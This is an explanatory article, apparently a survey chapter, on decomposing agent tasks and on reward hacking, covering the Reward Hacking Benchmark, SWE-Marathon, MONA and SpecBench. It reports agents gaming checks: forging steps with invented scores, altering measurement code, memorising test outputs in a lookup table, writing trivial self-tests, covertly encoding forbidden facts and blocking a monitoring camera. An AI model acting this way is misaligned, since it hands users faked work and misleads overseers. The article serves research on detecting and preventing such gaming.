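The same two methods fail in other ways that have parallels in office work. In one environment, a household robot must make sure three chores are done, each with a one-in-three chance of being done already. The robot can't see the kitchen from the foyer, but independent updating treats each step there as a new one-in-three chance that the dishes are clean. After ten steps it puts the probability at 98%, and agents often stayed in the foyer and never entered the kitchen. In another environment, a delivery vehicle's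 camera only faces forward, so it can't see the traffic light when reversing through a junction. Thresholding records no violation because the light is probably not red, and agents often reversed through red lights to save time. An office agent would benefit from the same gap if it did the questionable part of a job where nothing is logged.

The remedy in the 2024 paper is to train a neural network to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history of the run, so that it can learn which observations repeat each other. Agents with this predictor performed about as well as agents with perfect labels in all four test environments, and in the mine they dug at several different squares. But in each environment except the mine, the predictor needed 2,000 runs labelled with the true state. Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, with no extra training, detected events in the traffic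 environment nearly as well as a purpose-built classifier. But a general-purpose model like this can be used directly only in the two weaker methods, because the remedy needs a predictor trained for the particular task. A company that asks a language model after every command whether the step is finished, and believes the first "yes", is using one of the weaker methods.

### Checks that expect errors

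Even a very accurate detector can be wrong much of the time if the event it looks for is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, illustrate this with an office of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor detects 99% of real visits and stays silent on 99% of other squares. When it fires, the probability that the agent is really at a coffee machine is

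$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

About one detection in three is false. For a location that occupies a single square, the same formula gives a 0.48 probability that a detection is true, so slightly more than half of detections are false.

Few of an agent's commands finish a subtask. If an agent issues 200 commands to complete one subtask, and a check with a 1% false-positive rate runs after each command, the check will wrongly report completion about twice. Running the check only when the agent requests it avoids most of these errors, but also lets the agent choose when it is checked.

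Parac and colleagues extend a method from *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024). Their method allows for such errors by tracking the probability of each machine state, and it learns the machine itself from noisy runs. With one unreliable sensor, agents using the method did about as well on most tasks as agents with a hand-written machine, even when a fifth of that sensor's detections were false. Agents that treated the same labels as correct did much worse.

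With sensors at that level of reliability, agents learned to visit up to three locations in sequence. Performance started to decline at four and collapsed at five, because the chance of recording a successful run without any label errors shrinks exponentially with the number of subtasks. When every sensor in the coffee task was noisy, the learned machine beat the hand-written one. The hand-written machine added a small probability of having finished at every step, which could end a run before the agent had done the task.

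The method relies on two assumptions that gaming would break. The first is that each label depends only on its own sensor's current reading. The method updates its probabilities the same way as the robot that kept digging, and it rewards the agent during training according to those probabilities, so if a sensor always erred in the same place, the method could reward the agent for going there. The second assumption is that somebody knows for certain whether the whole run succeeded. Parac and colleagues suggest a human supervisor who can judge this accurately, but the company in the pipeline example has only a test that accepts any report with a score.

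### Six checks and two very different probabilities

Suppose a task has six checks, and an agent can fool each with an independent probability of 0.05. If a hack has to beat all six, it works with probability

$$0.05^6 \approx 0.000000016,$$

or about 1.6 in 100 million. If beating any one of them is enough, the probability is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26.$$

The first case resembles an agent that does no work and fakes every stage. An agent that invented a whole software port, for example, would have to get past the tests for each module. The second resembles an agent that does nearly all the work honestly and cheats where it helps most. It might delete the difficult customers during data cleaning, or copy some of the held-out rows into the training data. The second case is also like security, where an attacker needs only one weak component.

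Splitting the work into more steps makes the second case worse if each new step gives the agent another chance to cheat. With 12 such steps, the probability rises to 46%. Adding a second, different check to the same step lowers the probability, so a designer gains more by checking the most tempting step twice than by adding steps.

But real checks are rarely independent. If the same language model judges all six steps, a style of log that wrongly passes one check will probably pass the others too. In the extreme case where all six checks fail together, the chance of beating at least one and the chance of beating all six are both 5%. That is better than with independent checks if beating one is enough, but about three million times worse if the agent has to beat all six. If in 1% of runs the agent can write to the file where the system stores all six results, the chance of beating every check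 is at least 1%, however reliable each check is otherwise.

Retries matter even more. If an agent that fails a check can try again, with a fresh 5% chance of faking a pass each time, it needs 20 attempts per check on average, or 120 for all six. If it had to submit all six pieces together and learned only whether they all passed, it would need $20^6$, or 64 million. Feedback after every stage is one of the main reasons to decompose a task, but it also lets the agent work out how to fake each stage separately. Limiting the number of attempts restores most of the protection. With three tries per check, the chance of beating all six is about 8 in a million.

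The figure of 0.05 is also hard to interpret. A designer might measure it by running the check on ordinary bad work, but an agent that can read the check, or has trained against it, submits a different kind of bad work.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take shortcuts in tasks made of dependent steps. It tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, each with a command line, Python and 15 minutes per task. The tasks fall into four families, each with six steps. In one family, which is close to the customer pipeline, the agent cleans event logs, validates them, extracts features, trains a model, evaluates it on hidden data and tests its robustness. In the other three, the agent traces a fault through server logs, speeds up a program or rebuilds a dataset from fragments.

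Agents did the steps either separately or in chains of 2 to 7, where later steps use the results of earlier ones. In a chain, the grader recomputes a fingerprint of the earlier results, so a forged file with the right format but the wrong contents fails. The benchmark scores correctness and cheating separately, and it detects cheating by applying fixed rules to logs of every command and file access. The exploit rate, the share of runs with at least one unintended shortcut, therefore includes attempts that earned nothing. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

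Each step also has a harder version, with more data and tighter limits but the same available shortcuts.

| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate | Exploit rate, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
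| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and their initial training. R1-Zero then went through reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples. R1-Zero's higher exploit rate (13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3) therefore suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits. The rest of their later training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

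The harder versions raised the exploit rate of every model. Honest solutions to them took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard versions. Thaman concludes that agents cheat more when honest work becomes long relative to the shortcut. This supports decomposition indirectly. If splitting a task makes each part easier to do honestly, agents may be less likely to fake it, but the benchmark didn't test that.

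#### What happens at the fifth step

Exploit rates were low in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the design of the tasks. An agent can check its own work on the first four steps, for example by counting rows or testing a file's format. The fifth is the first step that the grader tests against data or conditions the agent can't access, such as a hidden set of examples. An agent that can't tell whether its work is good enough may be more likely to take a shortcut.

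The explanation is plausible, but the hidden test always comes at the same position, so the data can't separate its effect from that of length. Moving the hidden test to step three would help separate the two. A companion set of chains, built from small tasks such as validating dates, also shows exploit rates rising with length, though only to 2.3% at length five. Agents can check their own work on most of these tasks, so length or accumulated difficulty probably accounts for part of the rise. The samples are also small. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so 8.1% is about five chains out of 65.

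#### Forged steps and what stops them

The most common exploit, at 31% of the total, was forging or skipping a step. In one run, R1-Zero found that the submission check looked only for a model file and correctly formatted scores, so it submitted an empty file and invented scores. Other agents found answers in files near the task, changed the code that measured their work, or wrote solutions that handled only the visible test cases. Among the models that expose their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would have missed the other 28%.

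Enforcing the order of steps should prevent agents from forging or skipping them. To test stricter checks on the benchmark, Thaman added four defences, first one at a time and then together.

| Defence | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| New file names or codes in every run | 5.2% |
| Proof that each step really ran | 4.4% |
| Access only to the files the step needs | 4.1% |
| Protected grading files and strict format rules | 3.8% |
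| All four | 0.8% |

The proof that a step ran could be a result that matches the grader's own recomputation, or a log or token that only the real step produces. Requiring this proof, without other measures, removed about a third of exploits, close to the share that consisted of forging or skipping steps. The match may be a coincidence, because Thaman doesn't break down the remaining exploits by type, but it is what one would expect if the proof stopped agents from faking steps and did little to stop them from using answers found in a nearby folder.

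If the four defences had acted independently, each removing its usual share of what the others left, the combined rate would have been about 1.3%. The measured rate was somewhat lower, which suggests that they mostly closed different routes. An agent needs only one route, as in the 26% case above, so checking steps without closing the other routes leaves most of the problem. Task completion barely fell, from 83.2% without the defences to 82.8% with all four.

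All 13 models now have successors, so the rates are out of date. The samples are too small to rank models with similar rates reliably, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. The undefended rate of 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the standard rates, and Thaman doesn't explain why. The main limitation for judging decomposition is that every chain was already split into steps. A longer chain makes the job both longer and harder, and no agent received the same work as a single undivided task. The results therefore show that checking steps more strictly reduces exploits, but not whether dividing the task does.

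### SWE-Marathon

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, took nearly the opposite approach to checking. Their benchmark has 20 software projects that would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours, such as building a C compiler or a working copy of Slack. Agents get 2 to 10 hours. The instructions describe the outcome without prescribing steps, and Desai and colleagues deliberately chose projects that resist division into small, separate subtasks. Most projects come with visible tests that the agent can run as it works. Hidden tests then score only the finished software, however the agent produced it. (SpecBench, another benchmark, measures reward hacking by the gap between visible and hidden test results.)

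The study ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each project, for 1,300 runs. A language model read every run and rated how suspicious it was. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, it submitted work that contained a clear attempt to bypass the tests. None of the 132 earned any reward. The rate of submitted exploits was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. These models are newer than the ones Thaman tested, but their developers have since replaced them too.

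Three layers of defence produced the zero. Before accepting a project, the designers had an agent search for ways to cheat on it, and fixed those that worked. During a run, software looked for signs of tampering and restricted network access on projects where access would help cheating. Afterwards, on some projects, another agent operated the finished product as a user would. The final reward was the lower of that agent's score and the ordinary test score, so a product had to satisfy both. A cheating agent therefore has to beat every check, which the six-check calculation shows is the much harder case.

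The zero covers only exploits that the audit recognised. If an agent fooled the tests and left no trace, the study counted its run as an honest success. Even for recognisable exploits, 132 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The tests were also hard to pass by any means, since no combination passed more than 30% of its runs. Agents kept submitting exploits even though the defences stopped them from succeeding. This matters less in training, where failed exploits aren't reinforced, than in ordinary use, where the user is left with faked work.

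SWE-Marathon suggests that strong tests of a finished product can keep exploits from succeeding without any checks on intermediate steps. It doesn't show that step checks are unnecessary, because Desai and colleagues didn't try adding them. Such checks might have helped especially with honest failures, since an agent that can't tell when its work is finished needs outside checks even if it never tries to cheat. Of 526 failed runs classified in detail, 81 involved reward hacking, while 219 ended with software that didn't work and 40 with an agent that stopped too early. In all but two of the 526, the classifier found signs that the agent had tested its work inadequately.

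## Limiting how far ahead training looks

A completion check judges a subtask when it ends, but training may still reinforce the work on it because of rewards that come much later. For example, if deleting difficult customers later raises the evaluation score, ordinary reinforcement learning partly credits the deletion. A designer can prevent this by shortening the optimisation horizon so that later rewards no longer count.

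### Hacks within one step and across several

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step reward hacking*, the agent takes an undesired action and gets a high reward for it. In *multi-step reward hacking*, it follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return, and at least two of its steps are necessary for that return but not sufficient on their own. A step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could react to.

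Suppose each of the pipeline's five stages is one step. Writing an invented score in the report is a single-step hack, because the company's test rewards the report itself. Deleting the difficult customers is a multi-step hack if the reward depends on the evaluation score, because the deletion raises that score only if the agent later evaluates a model on the trimmed table instead of the full one.

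Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to detect. There are more possible sequences than single actions, and early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. They can also take the agent into situations that no human has seen before and that people judge poorly.

### Supervising the process

The idea of judging actions by how good they look in advance is older. In *Approval-directed agents* (2014), Paul Christiano proposed agents that take the action their overseer (the person or model judging them) would rate most highly, instead of the one that best achieves some goal. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, makes a related case for building AI systems out of steps that people can understand and supervising those steps directly, rather than optimising the whole system for its final results. This is an argument for decomposition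 as a safeguard, since a task has to be divided into steps before anyone can supervise them.

Rewarding the steps doesn't remove the incentive from the outcome. Even if a process reward model scores every step, training may still pass later rewards back to earlier ones. The agent then learns a process that looks good and leads to a high final reward, which it can do by hiding a trick inside a step that looks fine. In the discussion under a blog post about the paper by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, Shah treats the choice between process and outcome feedback as largely separate from the choice of whether training passes rewards backwards in time.

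### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each step only on its own reward plus the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. What happens later has no effect on that step's credit. In state $s_i$, the two kinds of training favour the action $a$ that maximises

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary:}\quad & r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right] \\
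\text{MONA:}\quad & r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $T$ is the last step, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The ordinary objective includes the rewards that follow the action, and MONA replaces them with a prediction.

Suppose the overseer can't tell an honestly cleaned table from one with the difficult customers deleted, and gives both an approval of 0.8. The honest table later earns an evaluation reward of 0.6 and the trimmed one 0.9. Under ordinary training without discounting, honest cleaning is worth 1.4 and deletion 1.7, so training reinforces deletion. Under MONA, both are worth 0.8. Deletion isn't penalized, but the agent has no reason to learn it, and any extra effort it requires counts against it. MONA can therefore work even when the overseer doesn't notice the hack. But if the overseer finds the trimmed table tidier and gives it 0.85, MONA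 reinforces deletion too.

Unlike recursive optimality in MAXQ, MONA can still reward the agent for keeping a column that the model will need, if the overseer foresees the need.

An agent has a *control incentive* on something if it could score higher by setting that thing directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent choosing an action has a control incentive on the state and reward at that step and every later step, while a MONA agent has one only on the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a hack that raises its reward later, but it still gains by misleading the overseer about the current step.

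The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has an incentive to influence a variable if a path runs from its action, through that variable, to something that counts towards its score. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the score for the current action, so no path through later states reaches that score.

### Tests that a model writes for itself

An agent that writes tests for its own code helps decide how its later work will be judged. Farquhar and colleagues studied this on short Python problems with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model now several generations old. The model first wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of Gemini scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The model then wrote the code. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a penalty for length. Separate tests,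 not used in training, measured whether the code worked. Training used 649 problems and evaluation used 500, and each method had ten runs with different random seeds.

After 300 to 400 updates, both methods had made the model better at coding, but the tests it wrote under ordinary training were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the words in a string, the ordinarily trained model's non-empty test inputs were all single words, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. By about 500 updates, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the code returned its input unchanged. Later the model's code returned a constant. This model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on the separate tests. The MONA model's code for the sorting problem did sort the list, and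 its performance rose throughout training.

The rewards explain the difference. A correct but trivial test scores as well as a demanding one, so the model loses nothing at the first step by writing easy ones. At the second step, returning the list unsorted saves eight characters, worth 0.016 at a penalty of 0.002 per character, and the code still passes every test. Ordinary training credits this gain to the choice of tests. It would even reinforce worse tests, because the test-writing reward counted only a tenth as much as the coding reward. Halving the quality score would lower the total reward by 0.05, while passing one more test in ten would raise it by 0.1. MONA doesn't reinforce this trade, because the coding reward doesn't count towards the choice of tests.

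MONA's rewards didn't favor broad tests either, so the MONA model's better coverage probably came from habits it had before this training, which the rewards didn't discourage. A model that already wrote evasive tests might keep writing them if the overseer didn't penalize them. The prompt, which was the same for both methods, may also have mattered. It told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Without this instruction, the model would have been too good at these problems to show any improvement.

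#### The control

The comparison is unusually informative about decomposition because both methods used the same two steps and the same reward for each step, and differed only in whether training passed the second reward back to the first step. Dividing the task and rewarding each part did not prevent gaming unless the first step also got no credit for the second reward. Farquhar and colleagues also confirmed that both models tried multi-step hacks during training, so the MONA model did not avoid gaming merely because it never encountered a hack.

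No model did the whole task in one step, so the experiment can't show whether dividing the task made gaming more or less common. But MONA depends on the division, because it works by stopping credit from passing from later steps to earlier ones.

In another two-step experiment, where a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, ordinary training taught it to covertly include in its summaries a fact it was supposed to ignore, and MONA did not. A further experiment, with agents that could collude in auctions, was inconclusive about whether MONA prevents collusion, because under ordinary training the agents sometimes explored collusion but never settled on it.

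### A camera and two boxes

Two steps are few compared with the hundreds of commands an agent may issue. To study longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The intended task is to push one box into the hole, which earns 1 point. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn 2 points. Each move subtracts 0.01 points and a run lasts at most 50 moves, so the total penalty is never more than 0.5 points. Blocking the camera therefore scores higher whenever the agent has time to push in both boxes.

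Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon from one move to the whole run. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one move did the task as intended. As the horizon grew, agents blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, agents at some horizons performed well without hacking. When the agent had to use two or three boxes to block the camera, the horizon could be longer before hacking appeared.

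These agents computed their policies exactly, but neural networks that learned by trial and error showed the same contrast. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original paper's released data that ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. This confirms the published figures, but Heath did not repeat the full training. Farquhar and colleagues also started one set of runs from a policy that always hacked, and the agents unlearned the hack under MONA, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering it.

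The grid is weaker evidence than the coding task in one respect. Its approval came from a policy that was optimal under the intended reward, which subtracts a point for every box after the first, so the approval already reflected that the second box was unwanted. MONA also worked in the coding task, where the scorer had no instruction to object to easy tests.

### Where the approval comes from

The overseer has to rate each step on a forecast of how things will turn out. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before rating the steps, the ratings bring the later rewards back into training.

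Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this on the loan task. They computed the approval for each summary by giving the summary to a frozen model and checking the model's decision. Training still looked only one step ahead, so it did not reward the agent for cooperating with its own later self. But it did reward the agent for influencing the frozen model, and the gaming returned. The agent quickly learned to write summaries whose tone carried the forbidden information.

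They describe a range of ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The agent may mislead the overseer about the step |
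| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and rate the step highly |
| Finishes the task in a simulation, or for real, and uses the score | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation pays |
| Has the agent finish the task for real | This is ordinary training |

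The main experiments used the second approach. Rating a cleaned table by its later evaluation score has the same flaw here as in a MAXQ pseudo-reward, although an engineer may find the lower rows more tempting. Step scores that developers derive automatically from the outcomes of past runs also have this flaw.

Much current research on long-horizon agents tries to trace a final outcome back to the steps that produced it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes the difficulty of spreading one final reward over dozens of actions. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a method that uses the outcome to estimate how much each step contributed. More accurate credit helps if the outcome measure is sound, but if the measure is flawed, it also makes it easier for training to reinforce the early step that made a hack possible.

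MONA has a corresponding weakness with steps whose value only appears later. *The Horizon Gap* gives the example of an agent that writes a note to its memory. How much credit the note deserves depends on the later step that uses it, but under MONA the overseer has to guess which notes will be worth keeping.

#### A learned overseer

Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera grid with a learned one. One classifier predicted the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and another the probability that it belonged to a hack. The reward was the difference between the two probabilities. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

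That is a poor test of safety, as Heath also notes, because an agent that fails at nearly everything rarely gets the chance to hack. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. The design also gives up MONA's main advantage, because someone has to identify hacks to train the second classifier, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise them. How well a realistic overseer would do with adequate training is still unknown.

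### How large a step should be

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a function that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but MONA is supposed to reduce the need for such fixes to the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step as large as they can evaluate accurately, but too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage within it. Suppose an honest run of the pipeline takes 200 commands. With one command per step, the overseer has to judge 200 times how useful a command will be for a report that is still far away. With five stages of about 40 commands each, it makes five judgements about recognisable pieces of work. If the whole pipeline is one step, MONA is the same as ordinary training on a final score.

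Where the steps begin and end also matters. If the designer combines cleaning, training and evaluation into one step and rewards the score, the deletion and the higher score it produces fall within the same step, so MONA reinforces the deletion. The designer has to put a boundary between the start of a hack and its reward without knowing what the hack will be. The experiments with extra boxes suggest that complicated hacks leave more room for error in placing that boundary, but a designer can't assume the hack will be complicated.

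Shah discusses a similar choice for agents that operate a computer. If each action is a single click, he suggests grouping perhaps 100 of them into a step. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, because this seems safe and would prevent many simple mistakes.

A designer can also keep the steps small and let training count the next few rewards, as in the camera grid. A fixed limit is safer here than heavy discounting. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1,000 that arrives 20 steps later still adds about 11.5 to the value of an action now, whereas a limit of ten steps removes it. But rewards beyond the limit still affect the action's value indirectly, because they shape how the agent behaves in later steps, and that behaviour affects the rewards within the limit.

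A shorter horizon doesn't always make an agent safer or less capable. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-horizon agent can also stumble into a long hack if the preparations happen to look good at each step. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks, which seems reasonable. But because it can happen, nobody can prove that a given horizon rules out a given class of hacks.

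### Misleading the overseer

An agent trained on approval has a reason to make each step look better than it is. One commenter on the blog post asked whether MONA would produce actions that please the judge but accomplish nothing. Shah replied that the agent would be inefficient rather than useless, using the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer may approve a click on the wrong link, but at the next step the overseer sees the history and can approve going back.

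This works for honest mistakes that soon become visible. It is less reassuring if the judge has a consistent weakness, because every training step will reinforce whatever exploits that weakness. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a small model often learned to keep cheating on single-answer coding problems despite penalties from an AI judge. Farquhar and colleagues accept that single-step hacks need other remedies, such as better-informed overseers. They argue only that these hacks are easier to detect than multi-step ones and usually do less harm.

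### The cost in performance

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't maximise the total. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the possible loss with "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve moves in advance would probably have rejected it. In Go, that rejection would be purely a loss, since the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be faulty, an overseer can't tell from a high score whether a strategy that nobody understands is brilliant or a hack.

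How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. If the overseer's approval equals the true value of the best possible continuation, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value of continuing as some expert would, the resulting policy does at least as well as that expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove both results, but only for expected reward as the environment measures it, and real overseers' approval merely approximates these values. In the coding task, the MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

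When the paper appeared, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, and advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first. Shah commented that little serious reward hacking was happening, and even less that was multi-step. The first claim is out of date, given the rates that Roth and colleagues and Gray Swan measured in 2026. The second is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as one step. Opening a folder of answers and then copying one is a multi-step hack if each command is a step, since opening the folder earns nothing by itself. But if writing the solution is all one step, the same behaviour is a single-step hack, and MONA wouldn't help.

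### Models that plan anyway

Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) raises the separate problem that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted model. A language model can plan ahead in its reasoning, whatever horizon its training used. It might work out a multi-step hack and choose an action now that commits it to the later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues agree that this could happen. Their theorem concerns what training rewards, and a model's goals may differ from its reward. They answer that MONA at least gives the model no incentive to plan such hacks, but concede that the kind of model that does well in other ways might also plan them.

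The approval could even encourage long-term planning. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that training models to pursue long-term goals, even through short episodes, makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. MONA seems to train models this way when an overseer rewards each step for its distant benefits. The approval is supposed to favour only plans that the overseer understands, but a model could learn from those plans to plan ahead in general, and then make plans the overseer doesn't understand.

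## When every part passes and the whole fails

An overseer who approves each step of a task can judge every step correctly and still end up with work that fails as a whole. Subtask rewards and completion checks have the same problem. Passing every check guarantees a good result only if the checks also cover how the parts work together.

Suppose an agent has to build a database that answers SQL queries. In SQL, JOIN matches rows from two tables, and GROUP BY collects rows that share a value, for example to average them. The agent writes separate code for each feature. One test uses JOIN to match employees to their departments, another uses GROUP BY to average salaries by job title, and both pass. Then a user asks for the average salary in each city. Only the department table contains cities, so the database has to join the tables and then group the result. The query fails because the GROUP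 BY code handles only columns from the employee table.

Both tests were correct. The missing requirement, that each feature must accept the tables the others produce, belongs to neither feature alone. The number of these requirements grows faster than the number of features, since 10 features form 45 pairs and 20 form 190.

### When good parts guarantee a good whole

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) give conditions under which success on the parts implies success on the whole. They divide a task among *subsystems*, which are options with a time limit. Each subsystem $c$ may start in any of its entry conditions $I_c$ and must reach one of its exit conditions $F_c$. In their example, an agent crosses a maze with lava in some rooms, and each subsystem crosses one room.

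The subsystems are *composable* if, for every pair $i$ and $j$,

$$F_i \subseteq I_j \quad \text{or} \quad F_i \cap I_j = \emptyset.$$

So either every successful finish of $i$ is a valid start for $j$, or none is. Neary and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the whole task succeeds, provided each subsystem also succeeds with probability at least $p_c$ from each of its entry conditions. If the subsystems run in a fixed sequence, the bound is the product of the $p_c$, so a task with five subsystems at 0.99 each succeeds with probability at least 0.95.

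The customer pipeline can easily break the first condition. The exit condition for cleaning might be a table without duplicates or broken rows, while training needs a table that still represents all the customers. A table missing the difficult customers can meet the exit condition but not the training requirement, so the steps aren't composable and the guarantee doesn't apply. The company could add "no valid customer is missing" to the exit condition, if it thinks of this and can check it. Neary and colleagues assume that something reliably detects when a subsystem has reached its exit. Their guarantee also covers only the stated target, so if the target is that a report exists, a made-up report satisfies it.

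Language models have had trouble writing such conditions. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write formal specifications for programs of two to five interacting functions. Across the models, 99% of the specifications had correct syntax, but only 7% passed verification. The models are now old, and these figures don't show how much better they would have done on single functions.

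### SpecBench

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much tests of separate features overstate the quality of a whole program. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which check one feature at a time. It can run these tests as it works. An average of 93 hidden tests then combine the features. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

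$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap. They designed the hidden tests to check only what the written specification requires. Each task has a reference solution that passes both sets of tests, so a fully correct program has a gap of zero.

They ran the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode with models that included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both since replaced. A search program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and selected which version to build on. Agents almost always got close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden test scores under all three search methods.

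Gaps grew with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. This figure describes the worst runs rather than typical ones, and size explains only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). Zhao and colleagues point out that larger programs have many more places where features interact. Larger programs are also harder in other ways, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two effects.

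The table compares four programs that they describe in detail.

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database with separate features | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| C "compiler" that memorised the tests | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

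The SQL database failed in the way described above, because its GROUP BY code couldn't find columns that a join had added. The memorising "compiler" was a plain exploit. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its program looks up the input there and returns the stored answer.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler. The search program rejected it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests. The model produced the exploit, but the selection rule made it the final answer. A company selects in the same way when it has an agent retry a subtask and keeps whichever attempt scores best on the check.

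#### Adding tests that combine features

An obvious remedy is to let the agent see some tests that combine features. Zhao and colleagues tried this on several tasks and left the hidden tests unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. In their view, combination tests help an agent that could make the features work together but has had no signal to do so, whereas in the compiler, more tests placed more conflicting demands on closely linked code.

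That explanation is plausible, but the SQL task has only 11 hidden tests, so a change of 26 points is about three tests. The gap is also a poor measure of this remedy, because harder visible tests can lower the visible score, which shrinks the gap even if the program is no better.

#### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues also classified the programs by type of failure. Deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features that worked individually failed when combined, or the program missed unusual cases. The researchers don't regard the SQL failure as deliberate.

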